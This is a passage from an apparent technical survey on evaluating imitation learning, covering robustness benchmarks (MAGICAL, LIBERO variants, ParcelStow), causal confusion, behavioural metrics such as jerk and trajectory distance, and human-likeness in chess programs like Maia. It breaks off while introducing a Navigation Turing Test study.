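Hussenot and colleagues' results support the same conclusion for a wider range of tasks and methods, because policies that visited the expert's states also tended to earn high returns. But they chose policies by their resemblance to the expert and then checked the reward. To judge resemblance by return, we would need to know the reverse, that policies with high returns also behave like the expert.

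The Walker2d plots don't settle that either. Each plot follows a single clone from poor to good, and both quantities improve during training. They could therefore correlate strongly across the whole run even if two finished policies with the same return walked quite differently. A more direct test would train many imitators by different methods, keep those whose returns match the expert's, and compare how far they are from the expert.

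## Experiments that change the conditions after training

Researchers can change the conditions after training to rule out the possibility that the imitator succeeds only by replaying the demonstrations. If they change one condition at a time, they can also find out which features of the demonstrations the imitator depended on.

Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*, built eight tasks for this purpose. A small robot with a gripper drives around a flat workspace with coloured blocks and coloured goal regions. The tasks include driving into a region, arranging the blocks in a line, and pushing every block of one colour into the region of that colour. All demonstrations of a task began from the same starting arrangement. The researchers trained each method five times per task, on ten demonstrations each time, and ran every policy 100 times in each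 test condition. A robot that does nothing scores 0, and a perfect demonstrator scores 1.

| Test condition | What changes | Behaviour cloning | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration setting | Nothing | 0.64 | 0.72 |
| Jitter | Positions and angles, by up to 5% of their range | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Layout | Positions and angles, completely | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Colour | Colours of blocks and regions | 0.39 | 0.27 |
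| Shape | Shapes of blocks | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Number | Number of blocks, plus their colour, shape and position | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Dynamics | Friction and motor strength, slightly | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Combined | Everything that applies to the task | 0.19 | 0.19 |

These are averages over tasks, and the last three rows average the published per-task results. Not every change applies to every task. The number test, for example, covers only six of the eight. On those six, the two methods averaged 0.55 and 0.63 in the demonstration setting, so the smaller set of tasks doesn't explain the fall to below 0.1. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of the number of blocks, because their positions change too.

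Changes in position mattered most. In a task where the robot must push one wrongly coloured block out of its region, the imitator drove in a similar forward arc wherever it started. Randomly shifting and recolouring the training images helped with small changes, raising the clone's jitter score from 0.37 to 0.56, but its layout score rose only from 0.12 to 0.14.

Scores in the demonstration setting did not predict how two versions of the adversarial method would perform when conditions changed. Both versions scored a perfect 1.00 at driving into a region in that setting, one using images centred on the robot and the other using a fixed view of the whole workspace. When the robot and the region started in random places, the robot-centred version scored 0.71 and the fixed-view version 0.08. When only the region's colour changed, the robot-centred version scored 0.40 and the fixed-view version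 0.95.

### Cues that accompany the right action

Causal confusion, which de Haan and colleagues studied in 2019, is one possible reason a change of colour would stop a robot from driving into a region. A causally confused imitator relies on a cue that accompanies the expert's action but doesn't cause it. Demonstrations may not reveal which cues the expert was responding to.

*Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) describes the classic example of a car whose camera images include the brake indicator light on the dashboard. A hazard makes the driver brake, and braking turns on the light. Drivers usually brake for many frames in a row, so a lit indicator is a good predictor of braking in the next frame.

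Suppose a recording has 10,000 frames, and the driver brakes 50 times for 20 frames each. An imitator that brakes whenever the brake light was on in the previous frame is wrong only on the first frame of each braking period and the first frame after it. It makes 100 errors, so it predicts the driver's action with 99% accuracy. But it would never brake on the road, because the light comes on only after the car has started braking.

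*Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) states the problem formally. It divides an observation into a causal feature $u$, here the hazard, and a shortcut feature $v$, here the light. A policy that avoids the shortcut satisfies

$$P(a\mid u,v)=P(a\mid u),$$

which means that once $u$ is known, $v$ makes no difference to the action $a$. Training can favour $v$ even when $u$ is the better predictor, if $v$ is easier to learn. A light on the dashboard always looks the same, whereas hazards come in many forms.

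A test drive would expose the car's mistake at the first hazard, so comparing returns would catch this kind of confusion there, but it can't when the cue is as reliable in the test as in the demonstrations. If the goal region is always blue, a robot that looks for blue earns the same return as one that looks for the region. More demonstrations from the same setting don't help, because the region is blue in those too. Such confusion could explain some of the failures in the MAGICAL colour test, although the scores alone can't confirm it.

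*CUPID* (2025) describes a physical robot that had to take a book off a shelf. It was supposed to pull the book horizontally if nothing lay on top and vertically if another book did. In the training data, a white background accompanied the horizontal pull. In tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book was on top, and that book fell. The robot succeeded in 44% of attempts, and in 84% after the researchers identified the misleading demonstrations and rebalanced the data.

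Researchers disagree about how to classify these failures. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) notes that some earlier work attributes them to covariate shift, the mismatch between the expert's states and the imitator's. The paper treats the problem as unsolved however it is classified. Known examples have so far each needed a separate fix. They include the inertia problem, where a driving policy learns to keep a stopped car stopped, and the copycat problem, where a policy learns to repeat its previous action.

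According to *GABRIL* (2025), de Haan and colleagues' remedy uses interventions to make the imitator learn causes instead of coincidences. DAgger is more general but needs a lot of expert labelling. In the driving example, the expert would label frames with a hazard ahead and no brake light as "brake". With enough of these labels, the light would stop being a good predictor of braking.

### Mazes the imitator has not seen

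Gavenski and Rodrigues designed Labyrinth so that memorising the demonstrations wouldn't be enough. Each maze is a five-by-five grid, and the imitator sees an image of the whole maze, including the walls, the goal and its own position. Training, validation and testing use 100 mazes each, and no maze appears twice. The start is always in the lower-left corner and the goal in the upper-right. The demonstrations are shortest paths, which a program can compute for any maze, so the expert would succeed in every maze.

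| Method | Training mazes | Validation mazes | Test mazes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 37% | 6% | 2% |
| DAgger | 57% | 5% | 4% |
| Adversarial imitation | 61% | 9% | 3% |
| BCO | 70% | 2% | 3% |
| SQIL | 4% | 1% | 0% |
| IUPE | 75% | 21% | 5% |
| Behaviour cloning, trained ten times as long | 100% | 41% | 34% |
| Behaviour cloning, larger network | 100% | 56% | 53% |

BCO and IUPE learn from recordings that don't include the actions, and SQIL uses reinforcement learning. All six methods used the same small network and learning rate, and none solved every training maze. Their low test scores therefore reflect weak training as well as poor generalisation.

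The two stronger versions of behaviour cloning both solved every training maze, as the expert did, but one solved 34% of the test mazes and the other 53%. Both learned from the same demonstrations, so the difference came from the training setup. The larger network's three-point difference between validation and test is too small to mean anything with 100 mazes in each set.

The larger network solved about half of the mazes it had never seen, so Gavenski and Rodrigues's conclusion that even this network did not learn to navigate may be too strong. But most solutions consist mainly of moves up and to the right, so an imitator can make some progress without taking the walls into account. A replay agent would show how many of the test mazes a fixed sequence of moves can solve.

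The six original methods were also tested on altered versions of the mazes. When only the start moved, their success rates were between 9% and 80%, slightly better than in training. When both the start and the goal moved, all six success rates fell to 0%. Every demonstration had ended in the upper-right corner, so nothing in the data distinguished heading for the goal from heading for that corner.

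The results were very different in smaller mazes of three by three squares, where behaviour cloning solved 53% of the training mazes and 66% of the test mazes. Small mazes often share a path from start to goal even when their walls differ. A separate test set is therefore a weak test of robustness if the same behaviour works in both sets.

### Robot policies under changed conditions

Several groups have applied the same idea to LIBERO, the simulated robot-arm benchmark. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *LIBERO-PRO* that the standard test repeats the training tasks with almost imperceptible changes in the objects' starting positions. They tested three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, which score above 90% on the standard test. When the objects started elsewhere or the task changed slightly, success fell to nearly zero. The best result they highlight with moved objects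 was an exception, with π0.5 reaching 38% on one of the benchmark's four parts. The other two models scored zero on that part.

One possible explanation is that the policy had largely memorised movements for familiar scenes. When Zhou and colleagues removed a bottle of salad dressing from the scene, the robot still reached for its usual place and closed its gripper on nothing. The robot also made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a string of random letters. One would expect this behaviour from a policy that had memorised movements, but these are illustrations rather than success rates.

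*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of them.

| Policy | Standard | Camera | Robot's starting pose | Instruction wording | Lighting | Background | Image noise | Objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
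| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |

Four of these policies score within three points of each other on the standard test, but range from 4.3% to 59.7% when the outside camera moves. π0-FAST has the lowest standard score and the highest score with a moved camera. The wrist camera accounts for much of the difference between the two versions of OpenVLA-OFT, because its view of the gripper stays the same when the outside camera moves.

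A high score under changed conditions can also be misleading. OpenVLA-OFT kept most of its success when Fei and colleagues reworded the instructions, but this was because the policy made little use of the words. Deleting the instructions made almost no difference on one part of the benchmark. When the researchers asked for a different object in the same scene, success fell almost to zero, and the robot tended to fetch the original one.

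Fei and colleagues also changed two conditions at once. If the effects were independent, a change that leaves 80% of the standard success rate and one that leaves 50% would together leave 40%. OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than independent effects would predict. Tests of single changes may therefore overestimate how well a policy will work in a new home, where the lighting, camera position and furniture all differ.

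Training on more varied data helped much more with some changes than with others. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 successful demonstrations in altered scenes and used them to retrain a version of OpenVLA-OFT. Its average over the benchmark rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. It rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose. The same automated process produced the training and test scenes, so these gains may not carry over to unanticipated kinds of change.

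Newer policies have narrowed some of these gaps. The policy in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) describes movements relative to what the robot currently sees instead of in fixed room coordinates. It scored 66.0% on LIBERO-Plus with a new starting pose, compared with 46.2% for the best policy in Fei and colleagues' results. It scored 98.3% with altered lighting.

Improvements can also depend on the underlying model. *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?* (2026) compared its training method with a baseline on 1,506 LIBERO-Plus tasks. With one underlying model, the new method alone solved 71 moved-camera tasks and the baseline alone solved 9. With another, the counts were 31 and 28, and the largest gain was instead on tasks that changed the robot's starting state.

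*LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the most recent of these tests, covers failures in more parts of the system than the others. It applied 22 disturbances, each at three strengths, to the robot's visual input, instructions, joint sensing and commands, and to the scene. It compared each disturbed episode with an undisturbed one that had the same task and random seed. The seven policies succeeded in 79% to 97% of episodes without disturbance and in an average of 40% to 63% with it.

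The policies GR00T-N1.7 and AVA-VLA both succeeded in exactly 95% of undisturbed episodes. With disturbances, their success rates fell to 57.4% and 49.7%, respectively. This difference is modest, and the averages depend on the mix of disturbances, since ten of the 22 affect vision and only two affect the scene. Results for single disturbances vary much more. Adding a distraction to the instruction reduced OpenVLA-OFT's success rate to 0.4% of its undisturbed rate, while several other policies kept over 60% of theirs.

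The effect of a disturbance can also depend on its strength. π0.5 kept 67% of its undisturbed success rate with mild motion blur, 36% with medium blur and less than 1% with strong blur. Another policy, TBD-VLA, kept about 68% at all three strengths, so something other than the amount of blur must have caused most of TBD-VLA's loss. The two policies' results show that performance under mild blur does not always predict performance under strong blur.

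Current policies thus score well above zero under many changes, but usually well below their standard scores. LIBERO-PRO moves objects and alters tasks, whereas LIBERO-MOR keeps the goal and mostly interferes with the robot's inputs and commands, so the rise from near zero in LIBERO-PRO to 40–63% in LIBERO-MOR doesn't measure a year's progress.

### Putting the expert through the same changes

The LIBERO tests compare a policy under changed conditions with the same policy under standard conditions. They don't show how much the expert's score would have dropped under the same changes. A delay in carrying out commands reduced the success of the seven policies in LIBERO-MOR by about half on average, but a person operating the arm with the same delay would probably also do worse. Without a score for that person, it's unclear whether the drop came from imitation, the harder task, or both.

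Enwerem, Baras and Belta (2026), in *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?*, tested the expert too. In their simulated task, ParcelStow, a humanoid robot with a five-fingered hand picks up a parcel measuring 80 by 55 by 40 mm, turns it 90 degrees, carries it 33 cm and inserts it into an open-fronted box with 10 mm to spare on each side. The parcel must then come to rest inside the box, tilted by less than 10 degrees.

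Only the speed changes, while the parcel, the box and the definition of success stay the same. Picking up the parcel and a few other phases always take 6.3 seconds in total, and the rest of the episode takes $7.8/r$ seconds, where $r$ is the speed factor. An episode therefore lasts 14.1 seconds at normal speed ($r=1$) and 10.2 seconds at $r=2$.

The expert is a program that moves the hand through fixed points. Enwerem and colleagues ran it at many speeds before testing any imitator, and chose the range from $r=0.5$ to $r=2$ because the expert was still reliable there. They then recorded 300 episodes at random speeds in this range and kept the 297 successes as demonstrations. The imitators receive the speed factor as an input, so they don't have to infer it.

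The main imitator used Action Chunking with Transformers (ACT), a form of behaviour cloning that predicts 100 actions at a time. Enwerem and colleagues trained it three times, changing only the network's random initial values, and called the results ACT-A, ACT-B and ACT-C. They also trained a diffusion policy and a DAgger policy. Every policy ran 100 episodes at each speed, from the same 100 starting positions as the expert. These are the success rates:

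| Policy | $r=1$ | $r=1.5$ | $r=2$ | Fall from $r=1$ to $r=2$, in points | Fall beyond the expert's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 100% | 99% | 84% | 16 | – |
| ACT-A | 100% | 91% | 53% | 47 | 31 |
| ACT-B | 70% | 58% | 36% | 34 | 18 |
| ACT-C | 62% | 44% | 14% | 48 | 32 |
| Diffusion policy | 68% | 73% | 54% | 14 | −2 |

DAgger never succeeded in more than 3% of episodes at any speed, which is too low to show an effect of speed.

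The expert and ACT-A were indistinguishable at normal speed, but the expert was 31 points better at the fastest demonstrated speed, with a 95% interval of 18 to 44 points. The expert's own decline is the right baseline here because it measures how much harder the task becomes. If $p_E(r)$ and $p_I(r)$ are the success rates of the expert and the imitator, the loss beyond the expert's is

$$\big(p_I(1)-p_I(2)\big)-\big(p_E(1)-p_E(2)\big)=47-16=31\text{ points}.$$

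Someone who tested only ACT-A would have seen a 47-point fall and might have blamed all of it on imitation. At half speed, the expert still succeeded every time and ACT-A succeeded in 84% of episodes, so all of the loss came from ACT-A. At $r=3$, which is outside the demonstrated range, both failed every time, so ACT-A's failure there is no evidence of a defect in imitation.

This baseline is useful for judging how well a policy imitates the expert, but not for deciding whether to use the robot. If a warehouse needs parcels packed at double speed, it matters that ACT-A fails almost half the time, however well the expert does. Subtracting percentage points can also mislead near the extremes, since a policy that starts at 3% can't fall by 16 points.

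The diffusion policy is an exception to the pattern. Its score fell slightly less than the expert's, and at double speed it did about as well as ACT-A, although it scored 32 points lower at normal speed. Someone choosing between the two by their normal-speed scores would have picked ACT-A and gained no benefit at double speed.

The effect of adding demonstrations also depended on speed. Enwerem and colleagues retrained ACT-A on 50 and 100 demonstrations. At normal speed, success was 27% with 50 demonstrations, 44% with 100 and 100% with all 297. At double speed, it was 46%, 44% and 53%. A learning curve measured only at normal speed would show steep improvement, even though performance at double speed hardly changed.

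### Where the fast episodes failed

At double speed, ACT-A failed mostly at the end of the task. It picked up and lifted the parcel in all 100 episodes and brought it to the box in roughly the right orientation in 94, compared with all 100 for the expert. This difference accounts for 6 points of the 31-point gap, and the other 25 arose during or after insertion. Of ACT-A's 47 failures, 35 were misaligned parcels and ten were jams. All 16 of the expert's failures were jams.

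ACT-A succeeded from 11 of the 16 starting positions where the expert failed. Across all 100 positions, both succeeded from 42, only the expert from another 42, only ACT-A from 11, and neither from 5. Average returns would not show this breakdown, and neither would testing the two from separate sets of random starting positions.

Enwerem and colleagues used a handoff test to check whether ACT-A was dropping the parcel. Each policy picked up the parcel itself, and then a shared controller moved the hand along the expert's path, measured from the hand's position at the handoff. In 300 trials at three speeds, ACT-A's grip always held until the parcel reached the box, which rules out dropping it on the way as the explanation.

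The controller then continued through insertion. At double speed, 95 of the expert's grasps led to success, compared with 64 of ACT-A's, 55 of ACT-B's and 15 of ACT-C's. The gap between the expert and ACT-A was again 31 points, even though both hands now followed the same relative path. This suggests that how ACT-A held the parcel, or where its hand was, contributed to the gap. Small errors that were harmless at normal speed may have caused failures at double speed.

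But the handoff test doesn't establish the cause. The shared controller carries any initial error straight into the box, whereas a good policy might have corrected it on the way. Position errors were somewhat larger in ACT-A's failed handoffs (median 5.5 mm) than in its successful ones (median 3.9 mm), but the two groups overlapped heavily. Enwerem and colleagues also didn't vary how many actions ACT predicts at a time, so they can't tell whether chunking contributed.

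Lack of force closure did predict failure. A grasp has force closure if its contacts can resist a push or twist from any direction. Across all policies and speeds, none of the 414 grasps without it led to success. The expert's grasps always had force closure, while 8% of ACT-A's, 21% of ACT-B's and 34% of ACT-C's did not. Force closure did not guarantee success, since the expert's failures had it too.

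### Objections to the comparison

The expert and the imitators in ParcelStow receive different information. The expert reads the task phase and the robot's joint positions from the simulator, and it keeps a running correction for small errors. The imitators receive 147 numbers, including the parcel's position, the forces on the fingertips and the previous action. This difference could explain part of the gap, because an imitator may be unable to reproduce the behavior of an expert that uses information the imitator lacks. The previous action is also the misleading cue in the copycat problem, though nobody has checked whether ACT relied on it.

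This objection weakens explanations of the gap more than it weakens the comparison. ACT-A succeeded every time at normal speed with the same inputs, and a user who inferred that it would match the expert at double speed would have been wrong, whatever caused the gap. Training another imitator on exactly the information the expert uses would help distinguish between the explanations.

A more serious limitation is that the evidence is narrow. ParcelStow is one simulated task with fixed friction and no cameras, and only one of the five imitators matched the expert at normal speed. ACT-B and ACT-C support the finding that ACT loses more than the expert at higher speeds, but the diffusion policy shows that this isn't true of every imitator. The experiment is a clear counterexample to the idea that equal success in one condition implies equal success in others, but it can't show how often that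 idea fails.

A test can also be unfair if it requires knowledge that the demonstrations don't contain. If a person only pushes a red square, the recordings don't show whether the robot should push red things or square things, so an imitator that picks the wrong rule has not necessarily learned badly. Nothing in the demonstrations given to the Labyrinth methods indicated that the goal could be anywhere but the upper-right corner.

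Toyer and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing demonstrations from which a human observer could infer the goal. But a network trained on ten recordings lacks a person's lifetime of knowledge about which features usually matter. A low score in such a test is still useful to someone who plans to change the colour of the blocks. To find out whether the method or the data caused the low score, researchers could add demonstrations that resolve the ambiguity and see whether the score improves.

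This objection applies less to ParcelStow, because the demonstrations covered every speed from half to double and the imitators knew which speed to use. But $r=2$ is at the edge of that range. With speeds drawn evenly, only about 40 of the 297 demonstrations would have been faster than $r=1.8$. At $r=1.5$, well inside the range, the gap was only 8 points. More demonstrations near double speed might therefore close much of the gap at $r=2$. Enwerem and colleagues' experiment with smaller datasets can't rule that out, because it kept the same even spread of speeds and used at most 297 demonstrations.

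## Experiments and user studies that measure behaviour directly

The tests in LIBERO and ParcelStow mostly judge an episode by whether the robot succeeded. To find out whether an imitator acts like its expert, researchers also have to record what it does along the way. These are the main measures:

| Measure | How researchers obtain it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Action agreement | Share of recorded states in which the imitator picks the expert's action | Whether a disagreement matters |
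| Trajectory distance | Gap between the imitator's positions and the expert's | Other routes that work |
| Path length | Total distance the gripper or joints travel | Whether the robot got anywhere useful |
| Smoothness | Usually jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes | Whether a smooth motion did its job |
| Collisions and slips | Count of unwanted contacts and dropped objects | Whether the task required the contact |
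| Stage completion | Share of the task's stages that the robot finishes | How well it did each stage |
| Human judgement | People watch recordings and compare them | Anything the recording doesn't show |

Passengers feel jerk when a driver brakes abruptly. If $x_t$ is the gripper's position at step $t$, $T$ is the number of positions and $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, *RoboEval* uses

$$\text{path length}=\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\|x_{t+1}-x_t\|,\qquad \text{jerk}=\operatorname{mean}_t\ \frac{\big\|(x_{t+3}-x_t)-3\,(x_{t+2}-x_{t+1})\big\|}{(\Delta t)^3}.$$

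The mean covers every set of four consecutive positions. Neither formula involves the expert, so path length and jerk measure imitation fidelity only when someone compares them with the expert's values. A low value isn't automatically good, because a robot that never moves has no jerk, no collisions and a path length of zero.

### Close to the expert but short of the goal

Trajectory distance compares the imitator's path with the expert's, but it can favour an imitator that misses the goal over one that reaches it. Suppose an expert reaches a goal by walking four squares east and then four squares north. Imitator A copies the first seven moves and stops one square short. Imitator B goes north first and then east, and reaches the goal in eight moves.

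A's average distance from the expert over the nine positions, measured in squares walked, is $1/9$, or about 0.1, and B's is $32/9$, or about 3.6. A also takes the expert's action at seven of the eight steps, while B never does, so A scores better on both measures even though it is the imitator that fails.

Many researchers use dynamic time warping, which pairs up the points of two paths in order to minimise the total distance between them, while keeping the points in sequence. This is fairer to an imitator that takes the expert's route more slowly, but it doesn't help one that takes a different route. A's total distance is 1, and B's is at least 16.

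In *Learning to Evaluate Autonomous Behaviour in Human-Robot Interaction*, Tiezzi, Apicella and colleagues (2025) found that a policy's distance from the expert can also be a misleading measure of its success on a physical robot. They trained a behaviour-cloned policy for a humanoid that waves, shakes hands and takes objects from people. They saved a version after each of 12 passes through the data, and three people tested the versions on the robot. The first version had the lowest prediction error on held-out recordings but succeeded in only 20% of trials. The last version was closest to the expert by dynamic time warping and succeeded in about 65% of trials, below the peak reached by an earlier version.

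Tiezzi and colleagues instead train a classifier on the human-operated recordings to recognise which behaviour the robot is performing. This method selected the eighth version, which was closer to the peak success rate. The evidence is promising but limited, because the classifier correctly identified only about 72% of behaviours in new recordings, and they tried it on two closely related policies. Success rates also varied considerably between the three testers, so the location of the peak is uncertain.

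### RoboEval's 104 comparisons

RoboEval, first released in 2025 and revised in 2026, applies many of these measures to the same policies. Its eight simulated tasks for two-armed robots include lifting a tray, turning a valve and packing a box. People controlled the robot through virtual reality to record more than 3,000 demonstrations, which also serve as a reference for the policies. The experiments cover six policies of five types, with one type trained in two ways.

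Besides success rate, the results include 13 measures for each task, for a total of 104 comparisons. The policy with the highest success rate was also the best on only 34 of them. If success were unrelated to the other measures, we would expect it to be the best on about one in six, or 17. A high success rate is therefore some evidence of good behaviour in other respects, but a poor substitute for measuring them.

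Two policies performed almost equally well at packing a box:

| Pack Box | Success rate | Jerk (m/s³) | Path length (m) | Self-collisions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 54% | 27.6 | 4.6 | 1.24 |
| ACT | 48% | 6.8 | 1.7 | 0.72 |
| Human demonstrators | 100% | 28.2 | 1.3 | 0.18 |

The difference in success is well within the margin of error, which is about 14 percentage points for each policy. But π0.5 moved with four times as much jerk as ACT and its gripper travelled 2.7 times as far, differences that the success rates don't show.

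RoboEval treats lower jerk as better, so ACT scores best on that measure. However, the human demonstrators' jerk was almost the same as π0.5's, so π0.5 resembled them more closely in this respect, while ACT was closer to them in path length. People operating a robot remotely make many small, abrupt corrections, which a policy can smooth out when it generates its own actions. Users would probably prefer the smoother motion, even though it makes the imitation less exact.

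The human figures come only from successful demonstrations, whereas the policies' figures include failures. In Pack Box, the two policies averaged about 570 and 610 steps per episode, compared with 130 for people. Some of the policies' extra path length may come from long failed episodes rather than roundabout routes. Comparing only successful episodes would be fairer.

In the other tasks, the extra measures show behaviour that success rates miss. When the robots had to stack two blocks, GR00T succeeded in 4% of episodes and the diffusion policy in 6%, but the robot's arms hit each other or its body 23.6 times per episode under GR00T, compared with 2.0 under the diffusion policy. In Lift Tray, three policies never succeeded but completed 35% to 47% of the task on average. In Pack Box, GR00T made no measurable progress in 66% of episodes, while ACT's failures were spread over several later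 stages, so a developer would fix these two policies in different ways.

Low jerk was a poor predictor of success in RoboEval. ACT had the lowest jerk on all eight tasks but the highest success rate on only one. Collision counts also need interpretation, since human demonstrators averaged 6.4 contacts with their surroundings when turning the valve, perhaps because the task is hard to do without any. Success rate still separated the policies better than any other measure, so the results support supplementing it with behavioural measures rather than replacing it.

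### Does smoothness predict success?

It would be convenient if smoothness could replace success, because a program can compute it from a recording without knowing what the task was. Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, tested this idea on two measures that an earlier method, RINSE, uses to select demonstrations for training:

- Spectral arc length (SAL) breaks the gripper's speed over time into frequencies. Hesitations and small corrections add high frequencies and make the score worse.
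- Trajectory-envelope distance (TED) measures how far a motion strays from a smoothed copy of itself, with a separate curve for each stretch between openings and closings of the gripper.

Bassi compared these measures with plain jerk and path length on a simulated task of picking up and placing a can. To test whether the measures detect skill, Bassi used 100 successful demonstrations from better human operators and 100 from worse ones. The test of whether they detect success used 3,900 program-generated episodes, each 150 steps long, 716 of which succeeded.

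Each result below is the probability that a measure gives a better score to a randomly chosen episode from the better group than to one from the worse group. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the measure tends to give the worse group better scores.

| Measure | Skill, all lengths | Skill, 140–175 steps | Success, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAL | 0.952 | 0.628 | 0.454 |
| TED | 0.558 | 0.359 | 0.376 |
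| Jerk | 0.584 | 0.896 | 0.706 |
| Path length | 0.783 | 0.429 | 0.421 |
| Episode length alone | 0.957 | 0.485 | 0.500 |

Counting the steps works slightly better than SAL, even though SAL scores very well in the first column. Worse operators took 304 steps on average and better ones 143, and SAL tends to grow with the length of a recording. Among demonstrations of similar length, most of SAL's advantage disappeared. That comparison included only 40 demonstrations, seven of them from worse operators, so SAL's 95% interval is wide, from 0.378 to 0.856. But SAL's score also fell on another task, fitting a square part, from 0.898 to 0.480, while jerk's rose from 0.431 to 0.896.

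The paper's title therefore oversimplifies the results. SAL ranked skill mainly because skilled operators finished sooner, and it didn't rank success at all. Jerk ranked both skill and success once episodes had similar lengths.

TED did worse than guessing at telling successful episodes from failed ones, and a few individual episodes suggest why. A smoothed curve couldn't closely follow a successful robot's large movement down to grasp the can, but it could almost perfectly follow a failed robot that hovered while its gripper opened and closed. Hovering still involves small, abrupt movements, which would explain why jerk did better.

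Bassi also used each measure to select half of the 3,900 episodes and trained policies on them by behaviour cloning, ten times per measure. Policies trained on a random half succeeded in 36% of trials, compared with 24% for those trained on TED's selection. SAL and jerk both gave 33%, which was not distinguishable from random selection. Training only on the 716 successful episodes gave 89%, so the data contained plenty of useful information that none of the measures captured. With a diffusion policy and five training runs per condition, selecting by jerk raised success from 12% to 21%. The usefulness of a smoothness measure can therefore depend on the type of policy trained on the data.

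This is a reason to check a behavioural measure on failed episodes, and to control for episode length, before using it in place of success. RINSE was designed for collections that contain only successes, which could not have revealed this weakness in its measures. The same problem may affect RoboEval, where completion time had a correlation of about −0.6 with success. Such a correlation would be expected if episodes end when the robot succeeds and otherwise continue to a time limit.

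The evidence on success comes from one task with failures generated by a program, and Bassi had to rebuild TED from its published description. The results are also more about choosing demonstrations than grading finished imitators. Smoothness is still worth measuring, since a robot that hands someone a bowl of soup should move smoothly whether or not smoothness predicts success.

### Predicting human chess moves

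Sometimes the aim is to resemble the expert, as when a chess player wants a practice opponent who plays like a person. Chess is well suited to studying this because websites have recorded hundreds of millions of human games, and programs have long played better than any human.

McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested how often chess programs choose the move that a person played. They divided players into nine bands by skill rating and drew 10,000 games from each. They excluded each player's first five moves, which people often memorise, and any move made with less than 30 seconds on the clock. This left about 500,000 positions per band.

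The study trained a chess program called Maia for each rating band on 12 million human games. Maia is a behaviour-cloned policy, since it learns to predict the recorded move. The study compared it with Stockfish, the strongest chess program at the time, and with Leela, which learns by playing against itself.

| Program | Human moves predicted |
|---|---|
| Stockfish, at various search depths | 33–41% |
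| Leela, strongest version tested | up to 46% |
| Maia | 46–53% |

Weakening a chess engine doesn't make it play like a weak person. A weakened Stockfish might win as many games as a weak player and still make different mistakes. Stockfish predicted human moves more often when it looked ahead 15 moves, counting both sides' moves, than when it looked ahead only one or five, even for fairly weak players. Each Maia model, by contrast, was most accurate for players near the level it had trained on, and it predicted even large blunders better than Leela did.

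Strength doesn't determine behaviour among engines either. The deepest Stockfish and the strongest Leela in the tests chose the same move in only 47% of positions. Some of these disagreements are harmless, because a position can have several good moves.

Engines such as Leela need to look ahead to play well, but looking ahead reduced Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Giving Maia the previous six moves by each side raised its accuracy by about 3 points. People seem to choose moves partly based on earlier plans, so a policy that sees only the current board can't fully imitate them.

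Newer programs predict human moves better. Maia's successor, *Maia-2* (2024), covers all skill levels with one network, and its evaluation also checks whether the predictions are coherent from one level to the next. Allie, from *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024), also models how long people think and when they resign. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) compared several of these programs on 884,049 positions. The original Maia predicted 51.6% of moves, Maia-2 52.0%, Allie 55.9%, and their own Maia-3 57.1%. A perfect score is unrealistic because two people with the same rating can play different moves in the same position.

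Monroe and colleagues also used their network design in Leela, which became more than 100 rating points stronger and beat Stockfish in several tournaments. They conclude that strength and human likeness don't have to be opposing goals. Their results support this for the network design but not for a single trained program, because they trained Maia-3 on human games and the Leela network on Leela's games against itself.

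A program can predict more of an expert's moves than another program does and still play less like the expert. Suppose an expert opens with the king's pawn in 60% of games and the queen's pawn in 40%. A program that always plays the king's pawn agrees with the expert 60% of the time. A program that mixes the two openings in the expert's proportions is the better imitation, but it agrees only $0.6^2+0.4^2=52\%$ of the time.

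Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, compared whole distributions of moves. They adapted Maia-2 to 16 famous players and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence between each program's moves and the player's, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Without looking ahead, the programs predicted 45.5% of moves and had an average divergence of 0.141. With a limited search, they predicted 26.3% of moves, but their average divergence fell to 0.101.

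The improvement with search is not enough to conclude that searching made the programs more faithful. Even with search, the average program was as far from its player as some other famous player would be. Two separate sets of games by the same player had an average divergence of 0.046, and the most similar pair of different players had 0.101. Sogliuzzo and colleagues also warn that part of the improvement may come from smoothing. They placed all moves on a 15-by-15 grid before comparing them, so two different moves can count as the same.

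### Can people tell the difference?

Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021), in *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, asked people directly whether a program seemed human, which a measure of move distributions can't establish. In a video game, a character had to run to one of 16 places on a large map. Seven people recorded games, and two programs learned the task by reinforcement learning until they reached the goal reliably. One program, called symbolic, received only a few numbers about its position and goal, while the other, called hybrid, also received a coarse depth image.

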